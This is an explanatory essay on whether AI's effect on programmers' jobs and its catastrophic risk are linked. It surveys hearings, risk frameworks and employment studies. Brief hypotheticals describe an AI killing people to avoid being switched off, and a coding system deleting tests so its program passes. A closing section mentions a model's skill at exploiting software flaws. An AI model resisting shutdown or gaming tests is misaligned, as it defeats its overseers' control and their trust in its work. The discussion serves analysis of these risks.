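# Are AI's threat to programmers' jobs and its threat to civilisation separate questions?

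## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and programmers' jobs involves two fears. One is that AI will take over paid work, with programming among the first jobs to go. The other is that advanced AI will kill a large part of humanity or end human control over the future. Some writers treat these as one problem, while others regard job loss as an ordinary economic matter and expect any catastrophe to have a different cause. Software is a natural case for examining the disagreement because AI systems now write much of the world's new code and are themselves software.

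### An exchange in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a US senator from Connecticut, chaired a subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. One witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Blumenthal quoted an old statement of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called that effect "really my biggest nightmare, in the long term". The quotations are from the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

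The sentence opens Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which describes a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal because it does not much care about them either way. The post does not mention employment. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a repost on LessWrong, dates the text to before the founding of OpenAI. Twitter users mocked the senator, "quite reasonably" according to Whittlestone in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, though she goes on to argue that the two threats may be closer than they sound. She dates the hearing to July 2023, which is two months too late. She may have confused it with another AI hearing. The same subcommittee held one that July, with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the witnesses, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For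 Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Altman's reply in May dealt only with jobs. He expected a significant effect that would be very hard to predict. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was good at "tasks, not jobs", and would automate some jobs away entirely while creating others that he believed would be much better. Christina Montgomery of IBM likewise expected AI to change every job and to end some. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of the industry, thought AI would break the historical pattern of new occupations replacing old ones, though perhaps not for fifty years. He also said that Altman's worst fear was surely not employment, and that Altman had yet to name it. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that he feared his industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

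Legislators have since become more direct. In September 2026, as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports, a growing number of US lawmakers called for regulation after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned of human extinction. On 5 October the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to put a number on the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was acceptable, and Menin called the reply "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Nobody in that exchange had to translate the danger into lost jobs. How the two relate is still open, and most of the answers fall under four positions:

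- The two are largely one issue, as Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, maintains on the ground that people whom AI can outcompete for work will be losing power in other ways as well.
- They are separate and job loss is the lesser, the view of a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *In defense of technological unemployment*, who holds that unemployment and existential risk have very different dynamics.
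- They are separate and job loss is the more urgent, because unemployment is a realistic prospect and extinction is science fiction (a view that Grace describes without sharing it).
- Software jobs will largely adapt, as they did when operating systems took over work that programmers used to do by hand, an episode that O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* recounts.

A person can hold more than one of these positions. The forecast that programmers will adapt does not cover catastrophe, so someone may accept it and still fear extinction. It is also much the easiest of the four to check. O'Reilly's *Fearing the Wrong Thing* predicted that the job market for programmers was "likely to remain great", which employment data can confirm or refute. The third position assumes that unemployment comes soon and anything stranger comes much later. Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI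 vs. most important century AI* disputes this, arguing that AI might bring wild new technologies, and possibly extinction, without ever having made anyone totally unemployable.

### What can happen to a job

*Labour disruption* is any large change that AI causes in hiring, pay, tasks or employment. It can happen without layoffs, as when a company keeps all its programmers but stops hiring graduates. *Displacement* is the narrower case in which AI does work that employers used to pay people to do, and fewer people have jobs doing it. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, or that people use it for, and does not measure job losses.

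Suppose a company employs ten programmers and AI halves the human hours each new feature takes. The programmers' exposure is high. If customers want as many features as before, five programmers can do the work, and displacement is likely. If cheaper software leads customers to order twice as many features, the company still needs all ten. Their working day has changed a great deal, which counts as labour disruption, but nobody has been displaced.

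"Unemployment", the usual word in this debate, is an imprecise term for the harm. Another commenter in *In defense of technological unemployment* points out that retired people have no jobs and are often content, while everyone in a starving society may work all day. On this account, the harm comes from falling wages and the poverty that follows. A count of the unemployed would miss a programmer who keeps her job at half the salary.

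Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs matters here because typing code is only part of what programmers do. If a bank wants to let customers split a restaurant bill by phone, someone has to decide what the feature should do, including what happens when one of the diners never pays. A programmer writes the code and tests it on ordinary and awkward inputs to see whether it fails. A colleague reviews the change by reading it before it is added to the rest of the bank's software. Deployment puts the new version on the machines that customers use, often a few at a time so that the team can withdraw it if something breaks. The maintenance that follows can last for years and involves repairing faults, closing security holes and adjusting the feature when phones or banking laws change.

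Programmers have lost tasks from such lists before. In the early days of the personal computer, every manufacturer needed engineers to write drivers, the small programs that let a computer control its disks and printers. Windows absorbed that work, as O'Reilly notes, and most programmers no longer needed the skill. The precedent fits a technology that removes one task and leaves the others to people, but it is much less reassuring about one that might go on to do the testing, review and maintenance too.

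### What counts as a catastrophe

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of civilisation, such as mass death or the collapse of basic institutions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population over a wide area, with recovery eventually possible. Their historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. A tenth of the world's population is roughly 800 million people, many times the number who program for a living, so job losses among programmers could not reach this threshold by themselves. They would have to be part of a much wider displacement of workers or lead to something worse. Grey and Segerie do count mass unemployment as potentially catastrophic where it destabilises entire economies. However, their threshold counts people "affected", a term that can include those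 who lose their jobs as well as those who die.

*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It differs from catastrophic risk in that recovery is by definition impossible, whereas Europe recovered from the Black Death. Much of the present dispute concerns loss of control, since hardly anyone thinks that losing a salary leads directly to extinction. Whittlestone connects job loss to existential risk through the possibility that, if people no longer earned anything, humanity might lose control of the resources it lives on.

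*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system, or a social system, does what people want. If developers ask a coding system to make a program pass its tests and it deletes the tests, it is misaligned in a small way. An economy could also be misaligned, if it kept growing while serving fewer and fewer people. One LessWrong commenter on *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* thought that whether AI threatens extinction or more ordinary harms depends mainly on how difficult alignment is. If developers can make very capable AI obey them, the main worry is that a few of them will control it. If they can't, extinction is a real possibility whatever happens to employment.

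### Sudden and gradual disasters

Discussions of AI usually divide its dangers by scope and severity into existential risks and social risks, such as unemployment. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) accepts that the division is useful but objects that it leaves the relation between the two kinds of risk unexplored. She distinguishes two causal routes to existential catastrophe.

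A *decisive* catastrophe is one abrupt event. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so that they cannot switch it off, then uses their bodies as raw material. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from many smaller, survivable harms that weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until a further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In Kasirzadeh's account, a local disturbance spreads through interdependent systems and feedback amplifies it until, at some threshold, the whole system changes state. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may alter the climate irreversibly.

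Job loss plays no causal part in the decisive story, because the paperclip machine could cause a catastrophe while nearly everyone still had a job. In the accumulative story, it can be one of the harms that add up. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment among the accumulative risks, alongside the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and few of the promised new jobs have appeared, partly because AI systems maintain themselves. The 40% is a premise of her thought experiment, not a forecast. In her scenario, job loss occurs alongside mass manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the infringement of rights, and her argument depends on these harms reinforcing one another. So the accumulative hypothesis allows job loss to contribute to an existential catastrophe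 without implying that job loss alone would be enough to cause one.

Altman wrote in his 2015 post that things could get out of control very quickly, or so gradually that "we may barely perceive it happening".

### Five ways to be connected

Whether two problems are "separate" depends on what kind of connection is meant. At least five kinds are possible, and they may be connected in some of these ways but not in others.

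The problems may have a *common cause*, meaning a single factor that produces both. A hard frost, for example, bursts water pipes and makes roads slippery, but mending the pipes doesn't make the roads safer. Rising AI capability is the obvious candidate for a common cause of job loss and catastrophe. But a common cause can produce its effects at different times. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini judged that large-scale phishing needed models little better than those of the time, mass surveillance needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needed considerably better ones.

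One problem may instead cause the other. A leaking roof rots the beams under it, and unlike in the frost example, fixing the first problem prevents the second. Two claims in the AI debate have this form. Automated programming might speed up AI research and so bring dangerous systems sooner, and people who lose their wages might lose the means to restrain companies and governments. The claim about research doesn't require anyone to lose a job, because automation could speed up research even if every programmer stayed on at full pay.

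One threat can also be evidence of the other without causing it, as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. Shrinking employment among programmers might indicate how capable AI has become, if we can rule out other reasons for companies to stop hiring. Steady employment is even weaker evidence that nothing worse is near, especially if Cold Takes is right about the order of events.

Problems that have nothing else in common may share a remedy. Handwashing protects against both colds and food poisoning, although different germs cause them. A government that slowed AI development might reduce both the threat to jobs and the risk of catastrophe. More generous unemployment pay would help people who lost their jobs but would not reduce the risk from a misaligned system.

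The last connection is that the two threats compete for limited attention, though alarm about the threat to civilisation might also draw more attention to both. At the 2023 Senate hearing, senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds. Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare and mentioned jobs as he did so. Altman talked about jobs, and the threat to civilisation came up only because Marcus noticed that it was missing from the answer.

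## What AI has done to programmers' jobs so far

O'Reilly's forecast that the job market for programmers would remain great can now be checked against employment figures. The most detailed figures come from the United States, and they seem to contradict each other. Employment of the youngest software developers has fallen by about a fifth, while the number of people who write software for a living is still growing. The figures are confusing partly because they measure different things, such as tasks, finished software, hiring, layoffs and jobs.

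### From tasks to finished software

Programmers are more exposed to AI than any other occupation. In research from March 2026, Anthropic found that real-world use of AI covered about 75% of a computer programmer's tasks, according to International Business Times Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that by October, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were involved in one in three proposed code changes on GitHub, where companies store and review their software. A year earlier, the share was below one in ten.

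How far this speeds up the whole job depends on how much of the job is coding. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a 2019 paper that surveyed earlier studies and found that coding took from 9% to 61% of developers' time. If AI made coding instantaneous and everything else took as long as before, a developer who had spent 9% of her time coding would finish about 10% more work, and one who had spent 61% would finish about two and a half times as much.

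*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared how much code about 100,000 GitHub developers wrote with how much software they released. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, developers wrote eight times as many lines of code with AI agents but published only 30% more releases, which are versions of a program made available to users. Lines of code are a loose measure of work, since an agent can produce a long program as easily as a short one. Releases are closer to what customers pay for, though a release may contain a new product or a single repair.

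The gain may be even smaller inside companies. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and major features did not change significantly, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Colleagues' reviews of the extra code took up much of the time the agents had saved. Chen and Stratton also could not link AI to any significant change in total employment at these companies.

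### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have an explanation for the missing output. They compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is designing and writing the program, and the bottom is delivering it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for the result. AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two much as they were. In the bank example, an agent could write the code that splits a restaurant bill, but someone still has to decide who covers the shortfall when a diner doesn't pay, and the bank is liable for mistakes. Making that decision and taking responsibility for the result both require people who understand the code and the business.

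Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI need not take over the outer layers too. Once every company can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any of them a competitive advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They argue that these decisions never run out because software keeps growing more complex. On delivery, they argue that today's AI is too unreliable for a company to ship critical software that nobody has checked. If that changes, societies could still insist on human accountability through liability law and professional norms. Engineers would then resemble crane operators, controlling machines that do the heavy lifting.

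They also expect cheaper software to create more demand for it. Mechanisation destroyed most farm jobs because people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. If people are still needed at both ends of the process, more software means more work for engineers.

The sandwich fits the evidence on releases well, but the "won't" in the essay's title is harder to defend. Current systems are unreliable, but future ones may not be, and legislators and companies may or may not choose to hold humans accountable. The argument about decisions also assumes that people will always be better than AI at some decisions. If AI became better at all of them, a company would gain nothing by moving its staff on to harder ones.

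### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Layoff announcements are weak evidence of what AI has done to programmers' jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 121,401 cuts to AI from January to October 2026, against 54,836 in the whole of 2025, according to International Business Times Australia. The figure covers all industries and counts planned cuts, not people who have lost their jobs. The monthly count also swung widely, falling from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Changes in AI's capabilities can't explain that fall, so the count probably depends heavily on a few large announcements and on which reasons employers find it useful to give.

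Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the layoffs attributed to AI are "AI washing", in which companies present ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. Block, the payments company, credited AI when it announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap gave AI as the main reason for about 1,000 cuts in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to AI, but the chief executive denied the link. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

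Employers give a different account to the authorities. New York State added a box for AI to the form that companies must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. This is awkward for companies that boast of AI-driven efficiency, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the layoffs, because a company may have reasons to hide AI's role from a labour department just as it has reasons to exaggerate it to shareholders.

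Another survey in the essay supports a less dismissive reading. Of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 2% had made large job cuts because of AI already in use, while 21% had made them in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take the difference as a sign that executives believe misleading stories. But workers still lost their jobs because of what their employers expected from AI. Under the definitions used here, this is labour disruption without displacement, since no AI was doing the work. Spending on AI can have a similar effect. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, said in April that employers were redirecting the money for some roles to AI whether or not AI could fill them.

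In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the German software company SAP was considering cutting at least 10,000 jobs, about 9% of its workforce, as part of a shift towards AI. Sky News Arabia, which relayed the report, noted that the plan was not final and not limited to programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described SAP as a company that sells AI and moves staff from older products to the fastest-growing one. They regard this as ordinary restructuring.

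Laying off engineers to benefit from AI would be expensive, because the company would lose their knowledge of its systems and have to pay severance. It could reach the same headcount in a few years by not replacing people who leave, so any effect of AI should appear first in hiring.

### What happened when companies bought a coding assistant

Companies that buy AI tools differ from those that don't, which makes the tools' effect hard to isolate. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38% of US programmers. The firms that eventually bought GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were larger than the others and had been hiring faster before it went on sale to companies in January 2023. A simple comparison of the two groups before and after late 2022 produces contradictory results, because the buyers' technical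 hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the others, yet their technical headcount rose by 6.7%.

Raymond, of MIT, and Dillon, of Microsoft Research, got round the problem by using the dates when firms' GitHub contracts came up for review. All the firms already used GitHub to manage their code, and their review dates were set before Copilot was available. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software at a large company, so firms with an early review tended to get Copilot sooner. The date should not otherwise affect hiring. Comparing firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for one therefore resembles an experiment in which chance decides who gets the tool first.

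Twelve months after the review, the share of firms with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Only about one firm in five had bought Copilot because of the review, so if Copilot caused the whole decline, its effect on those firms must have been roughly five times as large. Raymond and Dillon calculate that effect by dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. In logarithms, this is −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, a fall of about 34%. The same method applied to quarterly figures gives 29%, the figure reported in the news.

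The 29% is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so the true effect could be zero. The 7.6% is more certain, because it comes directly from the comparison of review dates and is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate has been fairly stable between versions of the study. Using monthly data, Raymond and Dillon reported a fall of 36% in July, and the equivalent November figure is 34%.

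Two checks support the link with Copilot. Reviews that took place before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, which suggests that the later effect didn't come from companies simply resetting their budgets at that time of year. The later reviews also had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general freeze on office jobs would have reduced.

Technical headcount did not fall measurably, and departures did not rise. But a year of reduced hiring would change headcount too little for the study to detect. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% reduction in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of the technical staff. If hiring stayed that low, the gap would grow to about 3.5% after two years and might then be detectable.

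Hiring did not fall equally for everyone. Among firms that bought Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change. Juniors in jobs with less coding, such as systems and infrastructure engineering, were not affected either. Raymond and Dillon analyse such differences with an accounting identity:

*L = mT ÷ a*

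Here *L* is the labour a firm needs from a group of workers, *T* is its total volume of software work, *m* is the group's share of that work, and *a* is the amount of work each member does. If AI doubles both *T* and *a* while *m* stays the same, the firm needs as many people as before. But AI can also change *m*. Suppose juniors used to do 40% of the work, and seniors with an AI assistant now leave them 30%. The firm then needs a quarter fewer juniors, even if its workload and everyone's productivity stay the same. Since *T* is the same for both groups, any difference in how the firm's need for juniors and seniors changes must come from *m* or *a*.

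This pattern roughly fits the sandwich argument. Junior programmers mostly do small pieces of work that someone else specifies and checks, which puts their jobs in the middle layer. Experienced engineers also design systems and are responsible for them. Firms kept hiring them in similar numbers but became choosier. New hires were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. But the results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that demand for software will create more work for engineers, because any extra demand at these firms in the first year was too small to offset the loss of junior hiring.

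The study has other limits. It covers large firms, 47 years old on average, while smaller firms may use cheaper software to expand. People the studied firms turned away may have found work elsewhere, and the study does not measure pay. Its data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions about code.

### The youngest developers

The most quoted figure in the debate is Stanford University's finding that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20%. Reports differ on when the fall began. Tech Times UK, relying on CNBC's account of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, measures it from 2024. ABC Money's *The Coding Copilot Paradox* (2026) attributes almost the same percentage to a 2025 Stanford study and measures it from a peak in late 2022. ABC Money is a weak source, but the starting date matters because a fall that began in 2022 would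 overlap with the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a similar figure, 19%, but it compares young workers in all the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, with young workers in other occupations. The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group therefore ended at about 89% of its starting level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached had it grown as fast as the rest. Nearly half of the gap reflects growth in other occupations.

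The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The pattern persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so it also affects young office workers who aren't programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the divergence. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires. The link with education might point to another cause, or it might reflect AI's own effect, if AI is best at what people learn from books. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The records over-represent large firms, and the sample includes only firms that were in the records throughout the study period.

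Other research also finds that beginners are the most affected. Harvard economists tracked 285,000 US firms and found that junior headcount at those adopting AI fell by 7.7% within six quarters, mostly because of slower hiring, according to Observer's *A.I. Is Eroding the 'Bottom Rungs' of Career Ladders, Harvard Researchers Warn* (2025). Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* describes a study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning in which entry-level employees make up 19% of staff at start-ups built around AI, compared with 30% at other start-ups. Adjusting for industry and age reduces the difference to about four percentage points, so most of it comes from the kinds of companies being compared.

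Anthropic is an extreme case. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, even though it made more technical hires overall. About a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it is hardly typical, but it may have gone further than other companies in using them.

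### The occupation as a whole

US statistics divide people who write software into two main groups. "Computer programmers" write code to specifications that others supply, while "software developers" work out what clients need and design the system. In 2025 there were 92,230 programmers and 1,687,890 developers, according to official counts that Raymond and Dillon reproduce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation. On the 2025 count, that would be a loss of about 6,500 jobs. The Bureau expects employment of developers to grow over the same period.

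The number of people classed as programmers, rather than software developers, was falling long before ChatGPT. Desmond reports in *Programmers Are Either Disappearing, or Being Called Something Else* that more than a quarter of programmer jobs disappeared within about two years, while the number of developers rose. Some of the missing programmers may have new job titles, as the paper's title implies. Headlines about the collapse of programming often refer to this smaller group, which has about one member for every eighteen software developers.

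Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, avoid the problem of job titles in *AI and Coder Employment* by counting everyone in occupations where programming is an important skill. They found that employment of these "coders" has continued to grow since ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly. The slowdown remains after they account for slower growth in the industries where many coders work. Growth has been about three percentage points a year lower than they would have expected without AI, which amounts to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto warn against treating these as jobs lost, because many would-be programmers probably found work in neighbouring fields, as The Decoder reports.

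The number of developers and their pay don't suggest a collapse either. Lemire (2026) reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average salary had risen slightly, to about $148,000.

Advertisements for software jobs have begun to recover from a very low level. The job site Indeed's index of software postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and had climbed to 78.1 by October 2026, more than a quarter above the low but still a third of the peak. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to the Indeed figures in Tech Times UK. More postings do not necessarily mean more hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that AI may itself lead employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling.

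### How much of the slowdown AI explains

It is well established that entry-level hiring is under pressure and that the occupation has not collapsed. How much of the pressure comes from AI is disputed. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and changes in US tax rules made software research more expensive.

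Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the decline in technical hiring Copilot could account for. Between 2022 and 2024, the average firm's quarterly technical hiring fell 29%, from 55.3 to 39.2 people. If only the firms that bought Copilot because of their review reduced hiring, Copilot explains 19% of the fall. If every buyer responded as those firms did, it explains 51%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither estimate includes other AI tools.

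Remote work could also explain the gap. Most jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home. If companies find it hard to train beginners remotely, or fill remote posts abroad, they might hire fewer young people in those jobs even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap persists when they control for remote work, using data from Lambert and Schindler as well as an older classification. They also say the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them, which remote work would not explain. They argue against the interest-rate explanation on the grounds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

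Raymond and Dillon compared firms with early and late contract reviews. Remote work affected both groups alike, so it can't easily explain why hiring fell after the review. They also found no sign that firms moved technical hiring to India, though their estimate is imprecise.

Some evidence, however, links AI adoption to more hiring. Kishan's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports on a study of 41 countries by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink, in which companies that adopted AI added more jobs than those that did not. Senior employment at the adopters rose by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* also describes more hiring at heavy users of AI, but many of these were start-ups that would have been growing anyway. Raymond and Dillon found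 the same bias among buyers of Copilot, so growth at companies that use AI is poor evidence that AI caused it.

The best causal estimate also predates the tools that now matter most. Versions of Claude Code and Cursor, two leading coding agents, for large companies became available only after Raymond and Dillon's data ended. Chen and Stratton, whose records run to March 2026, found no significant change in total employment, but a sharp drop in the hiring of beginners can take some time to show up in the total.

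## Whether the skill that replaces programmers is itself the dangerous one

Coding agents changed programmers' work before they changed most other office jobs. This may be because AI has become generally capable and programming happened to be an early use for it. The threats to programmers and to civilisation could then have a common cause. Alternatively, code may be unusually easy for a machine to learn, in which case success at it would be weak evidence of dangerous abilities elsewhere.

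### Why software came early

In February 2023, Yellin named three conditions for AI coding to succeed in a field in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. There must be plenty of code to train on, someone must have a financial reason to build the system, and mistakes must be tolerable. Much commercial software meets all three. Programmers had put vast amounts of code on GitHub, and they are paid enough that saving even a little of their time is valuable. Few laws stand in the way, since writing an app, unlike treating patients, doesn't require a licence. Yellin expected healthcare, national security and other regulated fields to avoid AI-written code, though they might use AI to look for bugs. AI companies had a further reason to start with code, because they employ many programmers and can use a coding system themselves before they sell it.

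Code also suits reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by practice. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that an AI can learn a task very well this way if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success (quoted in Willison 2025). A computer can check overnight whether thousands of versions of a program split a restaurant bill correctly, whereas a lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times before the same jury.

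A single misplaced character can break a program, while an essay can survive a few flaws. This strictness, which Yellin had seen as an obstacle, helped in practice because it makes many errors easy to detect automatically. The early coding systems Codex and AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs and discarded those that failed tests. Developers have since used test results to train the models themselves.

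But tests can't measure everything programmers do. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, point out that a computer can easily check whether a code change passes a thorough set of tests. It is much harder to grade how well an AI serves a customer who has no exact specification in mind, or whether other people can maintain its code. These tasks belong to the outer layers of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich, which AI has changed least. AI's early success with code therefore owes much to how easy code is to check, and may not carry over to work where success is hard to define.

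### Does programming need general intelligence?

An older argument reaches a more dramatic conclusion. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and has three premises:

- To do a programmer's whole job, an AI must understand whatever the software is for, from banking to surgery, and this takes general intelligence.
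- An AI with general intelligence could do most other intellectual work as well.
- Such an AI would transform the rest of the world at about the same time as it replaced programmers.

If all three are true, there will never be a decade in which programmers have disappeared while accountants, lawyers and governments carry on as before. Job losses will also give no clear warning of AGI. Any job that AI takes over before AGI didn't require general intelligence, so its loss doesn't show that AGI is near. A job that does require general intelligence would be lost only after AGI had arrived, too late to warn anyone.

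In *The End of Programming* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the computer scientist Matt Welsh predicted that trained AI models would replace most software and that AI would write the simple programs that remained, leaving people with "at best, a supervisory role". He expected the same systems to fly aeroplanes, run power grids and possibly govern countries. He added that nobody understands how large models work, and that people who worried about a superintelligent AI running amok were right to do so. In his account, the technology that ends programming is also the dangerous one, but the danger doesn't come from job losses. In his slides for a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), he argued that people are bad at maintaining and understanding programs as well as at writing them.

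Some replies to the essay were about jobs, but a letter from Langdon addressed the danger. Langdon objected that nobody fully understands large conventional software either. Some systems exceed a billion lines of code, and many of the people who wrote them have left, yet the world relies on them every day. Welsh wrote back that people can at least read source code, whereas no one can usefully inspect the mass of numbers in a large AI model.

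O'Reilly saw AI as part of a long series of changes in programmers' jobs. The first programmers connected circuits by hand, and their successors flipped switches to enter binary code. Assembly language, and then languages such as Fortran, made both skills unnecessary. Yellin thought programmers "need not worry about their jobs". He argued that an AI trained on existing code could not write programs for new kinds of machines, and he asked how many programs for quantum computers AI was producing.

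Both forecasts have since proved partly right. AI writes much of the world's new code, as Welsh predicted. But Welsh also expected trained models to make most ordinary source code unnecessary, and agents still submit code to GitHub that an engineer can read. Yellin was right that programmers would keep their jobs, though his reassurance looks too broad now that large companies are hiring fewer beginners.

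The argument from general intelligence has failed if "programming" means writing code, because AI took over much of that work while other professions carried on. If it means the whole job, the argument is still untested. Erdil and colleagues count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. They think this would take an AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, and conclude that AI may start automating software engineering earlier than most other office work but finish later. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for automating such work, so it has an interest in presenting full automation as achievable, though their essay ends by inviting human engineers to apply for jobs there.

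The premise that everything changes at the same time is harder to defend. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Programming jobs did not disappear that month. Astra may not be generally intelligent in the sense the argument needs. If it is, general intelligence takes time to spread through an economy, and a start-up will adopt it long before a hospital does. AI might become capable of many jobs at the same time but still replace the people in them years apart.

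The argument also links the danger to AGI, but some kinds of harm may require much less capability. For example, an AI that couldn't run a software project for a year might still be able to hack into one.

### Building software and breaking into it

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. Suppose a bank's bill-splitting feature accepts negative amounts. A tester looking for faults to repair and a thief hoping the bank will pay him might both enter minus fifty pounds, and both must work out how the code will behave in a case its author overlooked. The thief then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.

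AI companies describe coding and hacking abilities as closely related. When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it attributed the model's success at finding and exploiting software flaws to its "level of coding capability". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is fairly direct evidence of a common cause, though it comes from the model's developer. Coding was also only part of the cause, since training in reasoning and autonomy contributed too.

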